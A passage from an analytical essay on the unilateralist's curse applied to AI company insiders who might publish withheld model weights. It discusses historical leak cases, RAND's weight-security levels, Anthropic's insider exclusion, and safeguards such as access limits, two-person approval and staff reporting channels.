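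The same sum can also come out negative. If nine acts each do one unit of good and a tenth does 20 units of harm, the net result is 11 units of harm, even though most of the people who acted got a good result. So the historical argument depends on whether the worst outcomes are as limited as they used to be. One commenter under the essay expects unilateral action to be good "until it suddenly isn't", because inventions are coming to have irreversible worldwide effects. Another replies that every age has thought itself exceptional. That is a fair warning against panic, but it doesn't change the fact that published weights cannot be recalled.

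The second reply is that other pressures, such as scholars' deference to authority, may have offset the curse in the past. Bostrom and colleagues think this has changed in science, where people now win prizes for being original and first. AI researchers work in that culture, but an employee who wants to publish weights also has a contract and the criminal law to consider. The reply therefore applies more clearly to publishing a risky discovery than to leaking a model. Accepting it also means granting much of the essay's argument, since on both views conformity does harm where people are already too timid.

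The third reply changes who takes part in the imagined vote. Ellsberg's colleagues might have voted against him, but a wider electorate that included the public might have supported him. Most people want that result, and there is a reason to include the public, since the government was fighting the war in its name. However, Hall could have used the same reply. He might have supposed, perhaps correctly, that most of the world's people would vote against one country keeping a monopoly on atomic weapons. An insider who can choose the voters can justify almost any disclosure, so the reply helps only if something other than the desired result determines who should vote.

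### What the recipients can do

Ellsberg's leak had no effect on the war until newspapers decided to print the documents and readers and politicians decided whether they changed anything. One commenter on the essay, discussing the printing press, observes that many people have to agree before a piece of writing can have any effect. Leaking a document of this kind moves a decision from a small group to a larger one, so the public could have ignored the papers if Ellsberg had overestimated their importance.

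Publishing weights has the opposite effect. Each person who downloads the model can use it without persuading a majority. The release therefore creates a much larger group in which the least cautious member decides what happens, and many of its members will not care about the common good. Suppose only one downloader in a million is willing and able to use a model to do serious harm. After three million downloads, the number OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was getting every month, there is a 95% chance of at least one such person.

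The article in *The Progressive* falls between these cases. It gave readers technical knowledge, but building a weapon still required plutonium or enriched uranium and a large industry, which governments could continue to control. Morland relied on this when he argued that the materials matter more than the information. His argument counts against publishing a model's weights, because the weights are the product of the expensive stage, and anyone who has them needs only computing power, which people can rent.

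Hall gave away something much closer to a capability, but he gave it to only one government. His reasoning depended on that limit, because two states with atomic bombs might deter each other if each knew whom to retaliate against. An insider who publishes a model to break a company's monopoly gives it to rival companies and governments, but also to anonymous people whom nobody can deter. Even if Hall was right about the balance of power, his argument would at most support sharing a model with one rival. The insider would then have to decide which rival to trust, as Hall did when he chose Stalin's government.

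People who leak documents can also withhold some of them. Ellsberg withheld the volumes about diplomatic negotiations because he did not want to disrupt efforts to end the war. Ines cannot release the part of the model that designs drugs and withhold the part that finds software weaknesses. She could tell the public about the model without releasing it, much as Rotblat told the public about the hydrogen bomb. In the mid-1950s he used an analysis of radioactive dust from a Japanese fishing boat to work out that the latest American bomb was far more powerful than he had told television viewers. His report became public despite opposition from British officials. It gave people a reason to worry about the bomb but did not explain how to build one.

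## Access, opinion and safeguards inside AI companies

An insider can publish a model's weights only if she can copy them. The number of people who can do so is the N in Bostrom and colleagues' formula. AI companies do not appear to publish this number, so outsiders have to infer it from security advice, company policies and arguments about what those policies mean.

### How many people can reach the weights

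For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report describes five levels of security, each designed to stop more capable attackers than the one before. The second level consists mainly of good ordinary practice and allows the whole relevant development team to access the weights. RAND warned that insiders are among the biggest risks to a company that stops at this level.

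RAND's protections against employees begin at its third security level. At that level, RAND would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data can leave, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 copy them. These limits would have changed the way many researchers worked in 2024, because popular software for debugging models and studying their internal workings gave users full access to the weights.

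Some of the experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless companies cut access drastically, for example to the low tens of people. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or not worth the drawbacks. The table shows how much the number of insiders with access matters if they follow the naive rule and judge independently. The figures are illustrative, and the largest group size comes from a dispute about Anthropic's policy.

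| People able to release the model | V = −2 | V = −3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 37% | 2.7% |
| 50 | 68% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% |
| 2,500 | almost certain | 97% |

Reducing the number of people with access from 100 to 20 cuts the chance of a very harmful release by almost four fifths. It does less to prevent a moderately harmful release, which would still have a 37% chance of happening. To bring that chance below 10%, a company could give access to no more than four people, which would be hard if it runs its models around the clock. The experts who wanted drastic cuts were right that the number matters, but any limit a working company could tolerate would leave considerable risk for other safeguards to address.

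### Whom Anthropic counts as an insider

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary policy, which it has revised several times. The policy's ASL-3 security standard protects the weights of models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company narrowed the standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the threats it covers, according to its log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

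"Sophisticated" here refers to a person's access, not their skill. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) defines sophisticated insiders as people who have persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. Ines and her four colleagues would all qualify. The standard therefore includes no commitment to stop the people who could cause the unilateralist's curse.

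The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the decision. Anthropic was mainly worried about large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from somebody finding a reliable way around the safeguards on its public service than from somebody stealing the weights. It also thought too few employees were capable of theft to affect the risk much.

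Having a small number of employees lowers the risk, as the table shows. But this reasoning applies better to a thief who keeps the weights than to an insider who wants everyone to have them. One employee who published a model would give a very large number of people a copy without safeguards, which is the outcome Anthropic was trying to prevent.

The exclusion also prompted a dispute over how many people it covered. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models in their own data centres. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a corporate espionage team at one of these companies could probably obtain the weights with a senior executive's support, although Anthropic had promised protection against such teams. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the same protections applied in every cloud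 environment. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 exclusion addressed the concern.

That answer seemed to make employees of the cloud companies "insiders". Habryka estimated that the excluded group would then contain 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic found the broader meaning natural, but did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights. He expected most of the people covered to work at Anthropic, and guessed that someone who could only log in to the same machines would find it quite difficult to get the weights out.

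Neither figure is a headcount. The higher one probably includes many people who work near the machines but could not copy a model, and the lower one is what some readers assumed. The difference matters because, at V = −3, the chance of a release is between 6.5% and 13% for 50 to 100 people, and above 90% for 2,000 or more. If a company's own staff and its critics can differ this much about who has access, an insider is unlikely to know N well enough to discount her verdict by the right amount.

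Karnofsky promised to push for a clearer text. The current version, in force since July 8, 2026, does not define "insider". The exclusion remains in the company's next risk report, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on it. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that it does not protect its weights against sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers, and says that no other frontier developer does either.

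Anthropic recommends much stricter rules for the whole industry once models can do most AI research themselves. It says companies should then be able to show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access could not use it to do catastrophic harm, and that the restrictions should cover everyone up to the chief executive. Restricting well-meaning insiders makes sense too, because an executive who can copy the weights alone is one more person who could release the model, and may be as mistaken as anyone else about whether to do so. But Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unless its competitors do.

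### Knowledge that no vault can hold

Limiting access to a model's weights does not limit who knows how the company made them. A company can keep the weights on a few secure servers, but this knowledge exists in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) studied how companies could protect their techniques and design knowledge. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

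An insider who could not copy a withheld model might still be able to explain how to build one. This would spread the model's abilities more slowly than publishing the weights, because recipients would need time and a great deal of computing power to use the explanation. The abilities would probably also reach fewer people, since only well-funded organisations could act on the explanation. But more insiders would be able to explain the method than to publish the weights.

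Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. This reduces the number of people who could leak a secret, just as access limits reduce the number who could release the weights. It also leaves fewer employees who know enough to tell the company that it is making a mistake.

### How widely opinion varies

Staff at the leading companies disagree, so the number of insiders matters more than it would if they all reached the same conclusion. Some of the more than two dozen sources who spoke to Mills thought that researchers would find a way to control the most advanced models. Others were unconvinced and wanted companies to stop training new models. Several employees felt that executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and researchers feared that the companies would put profit before safety. In reply, an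 OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic said that it might hold models back even when this cost it money.

These sources are good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weak evidence of how many. People who think their employer is taking terrible risks have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented staff do. Someone who thinks the company is much too cautious might also keep quiet, especially if most colleagues disagree. We therefore learn little from the interviews about the few people whose opinions matter most for an unauthorised release.

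The open letters of July 2026 have a similar limitation. Only a small minority of staff at the leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter in favour of open-weight models came from companies, so it does not show how many employees of the more secretive laboratories agree with it, though some presumably do. Someone who supports a slower pace might also want a particular model released, if they thought it was harmless and the next one was not.

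Suppose that 99% of a company's staff would oppose releasing a particular model, and that the people with access are a random sample of the staff. A group of 20 would have an 18% chance of including somebody in favour, and a group of 200 would have an 87% chance. Most people who favour a release would never carry one out illegally. But if any one of 200 people could release the model alone, a poll showing 99% opposition would reassure the leadership more than it should.

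Insiders can become more cautious on average without making a release less likely. Suppose that their estimates of a release's value average −2, with a standard deviation of 1. About 2.3% of insiders will think that the release would do more good than harm. Troubling test results then lower the average to −3, but people interpret the results so differently that the standard deviation rises to 1.5. The share in favour is still about 2.3%. This could happen if some employees take a worrying test result as proof of danger while others take it as proof that the testers exaggerate.

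People who are not optimists might also see some good in weights getting out. Under the post about Anthropic's security, a commenter suggested that poor security could slow the race between companies, because nobody would want to spend $100 billion training a model that competitors could steal. Stolen weights would also let others check whether a secret model threatened them. Habryka, who was pressing Anthropic to keep its promises, was unsure whether good security at the company would be good or bad for the world.

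This argument is poor support for publishing a withheld model. It concerns competitors and governments obtaining the weights, whereas publication would give the weights to everyone. The expected deterrent effect on future training is also much less certain than the immediate spread of the model. But someone who accepts the argument could be frightened of AI and still estimate V as positive.

Someone else may also have deliberately shaped an insider's opinion. RAND notes that a foreign intelligence service can hide its identity, pose as an ally and invent a story that fits an employee's beliefs, all without offering money. The employee might want the company to be more open, or want AI to develop more slowly. One of RAND's examples is Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba within American intelligence for well over a decade. Cuba recruited her because she opposed American policy in Central America.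 An insider should therefore be suspicious if an unusually sympathetic outsider encourages her to release a model. Even if she means well, the evidence behind her estimate may come from someone with bad motives.

### Which safeguards change the decision

Since opinion is likely to remain divided, a company has to limit what one person can do. Safeguards can reduce the number of people who can act alone or require more people to agree. The table compares them and lists what Anthropic has disclosed about its practice.

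| Safeguard | Effect on the curse | What Anthropic has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on the number with access | Lowers N | No public number |
| Temporary access | Lowers N at any one time | Hourly renewal of login for privileged accounts |
| Approval by a second person | Requires two people to agree, if the approver knows the purpose | In use for access to weights |
| Limits on outgoing data | Makes a release slow, so that others can stop it | In use |
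| Monitoring | Makes detection likelier, but leaves the decision to one person | In use |

In October 2024 Anthropic planned to end standing, high-privilege access to its model weights. Employees would instead get temporary access after giving a reason and obtaining approval, and most researchers would use tools that did not expose the weights directly. According to Anthropic, by February 2026 a second employee had to approve access requests. The commentary on the August report lists this control among ten. Anthropic withheld its caveats about six of the ten without saying which six, so outsiders cannot judge how well two-person control works there.

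Requiring a second person to approve access works as a consensus rule for releasing a model only if that person knows they are approving a release. Employees normally ask for access to repair something or run an experiment. If Ines gave such a reason while intending to publish the model, her colleague would be agreeing only to the stated work, and she would have decided on the release alone.

Suppose that 20 people can request access, each has a different assigned approver, and V = −2. If the approvers know that they are deciding about a release and judge it independently, the chance of a release is about 1%. If deception works on them half the time and they refuse the other half, the chance is 20%. Without approvals, it would be 37%. Approvers therefore reduce the risk far more if they ask questions than if they just click a button.

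Even an easily deceived approver may restrain a conscientious person. Under the approval rule, Ines has to lie to a colleague who trusts her and may share the blame, as well as defying her employer. Somebody acting for the common good could find this harder than defiance alone, and might start to wonder why a plan she believes in depends on keeping others from examining it.

RAND proposes something closer to a consensus rule. Under its third level, several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, must approve every request to make a complete copy of the weights. They know the request is for a copy, so they can ask where it is going. RAND also wants at least two people to approve changes to sensitive code, because someone who could rewrite the system alone might remove the need for approval.

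Companies can also limit how much data leaves their systems. The text a model produces takes up very little space, while the weights of a frontier model can take up a terabyte or more, so a limit can allow ordinary work and still make copying a whole model take a very long time. In one of RAND's examples, each approved researcher may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need more than 80 years to take out a terabyte. RAND advises companies to leave a wide margin when they set such limits.

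An insider under such a limit may have full use of the model but no practical way to release it, in which case she no longer counts towards N. If the company applied the limit to everyone, a release would need an exception that other people had to approve, so a limit on data can support a consensus rule. The delay also gives people time to notice and object, or to change their minds. But the experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful without disrupting legitimate work, and others thought they would severely harm that work and prevent little.

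An employee who is being monitored can still decide alone to release a model. RAND recommends telling employees about the monitoring, as a deterrent. It also cites American defence research on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of those cases, colleagues had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. If an alert arrives after somebody has published the weights, the company can identify the person but cannot do anything about the model.

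These safeguards work best together. With 200 insiders and V = −2, requiring any second person to agree hardly lowers the chance of a release, as calculated earlier. With 20 insiders, the same requirement lowers it from 37% to 7.5%, because a would-be releaser has far fewer people to ask. A company that introduces two-person control could therefore lose much of the benefit if it lets the number of people with access grow with its workforce.

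These safeguards can also block legitimate work, as when an approver refuses a reasonable request or a data limit delays safety research. Like other mistaken vetoes, these errors are usually easy to correct.

### Whether staff can argue with a pause

Technical limits can stop an employee from releasing a model on her own without persuading her that the company is right to withhold it. Bostrom and colleagues advise people to comply in action and defy in thought, which is easier for employees who can say openly what they think and have some chance of changing the decision. If employees can't do this, the company is asking them to trust its judgement without letting them test it.

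Anthropic lets staff report possible breaches of its safety policy, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among several recipients, at least one of whom does not report to the officer in charge of the policy. The company promises to investigate, to update the board every quarter and to protect anyone who makes a report from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to keep current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026 it published a revised reporting policy that added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach.

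These arrangements suit an employee who thinks Anthropic is being reckless. Ines thinks it is being too cautious, and withholding a model too long does not necessarily break any safety rule. Her view that a pause is causing deaths might not count as a safety concern. She could still comment on the company's risk reports, in which it has to explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic collects staff comments on these reports and passes them to the chief executive, the board and a trust that helps oversee the company. But the procedure covers whether going ahead is justified, and an employee who thinks waiting is unjustified would have to raise that herself.

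A company could easily correct this by stating, whenever it withholds a model, what losses it expects from the delay and what evidence would persuade it to end the delay. If Ines thought the company had left out the lost drug research, she could then say so, and colleagues could check whether she was right.

Written protections are worth less if staff doubt the company will honour them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found that they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, and said that talking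 to METR was the job.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired said in a letter that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell from these statements which account is right. If OpenAI's is right, the company was enforcing a kind of rule it needs, because an employee who decides alone which secrets to share is also acting unilaterally. Telling an evaluator a secret is still far less drastic than publishing a model. If the researchers' account is right, people whose work included outside scrutiny lost their jobs over how they did that work. Colleagues who do not know which account to believe may decide it is safer to say nothing.

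Their silence would weaken most of the remedies for the curse. An insider could learn less from nobody else calling for a release, and leaders would be less likely to hear that a safety test was faulty. Someone who had given up arguing might also become more certain, since nobody would point out errors in her reasoning. Being unable to object is a real grievance, but it is a poor reason to act on her estimate of V, because it makes that estimate less reliable.

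A company can let staff challenge its decisions about a model without giving them access to the weights. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to show its complete risk reports to all staff with regular clearance. It now promises to show them to at least 200 employees, and to show the rest a version with minimal redactions, because the company has grown and some of the information is very sensitive. Having 200 people who have read the evidence and can challenge a decision is a useful check on it, provided that few of them can access the weights, since it would be alarming if all 200 could copy the model.
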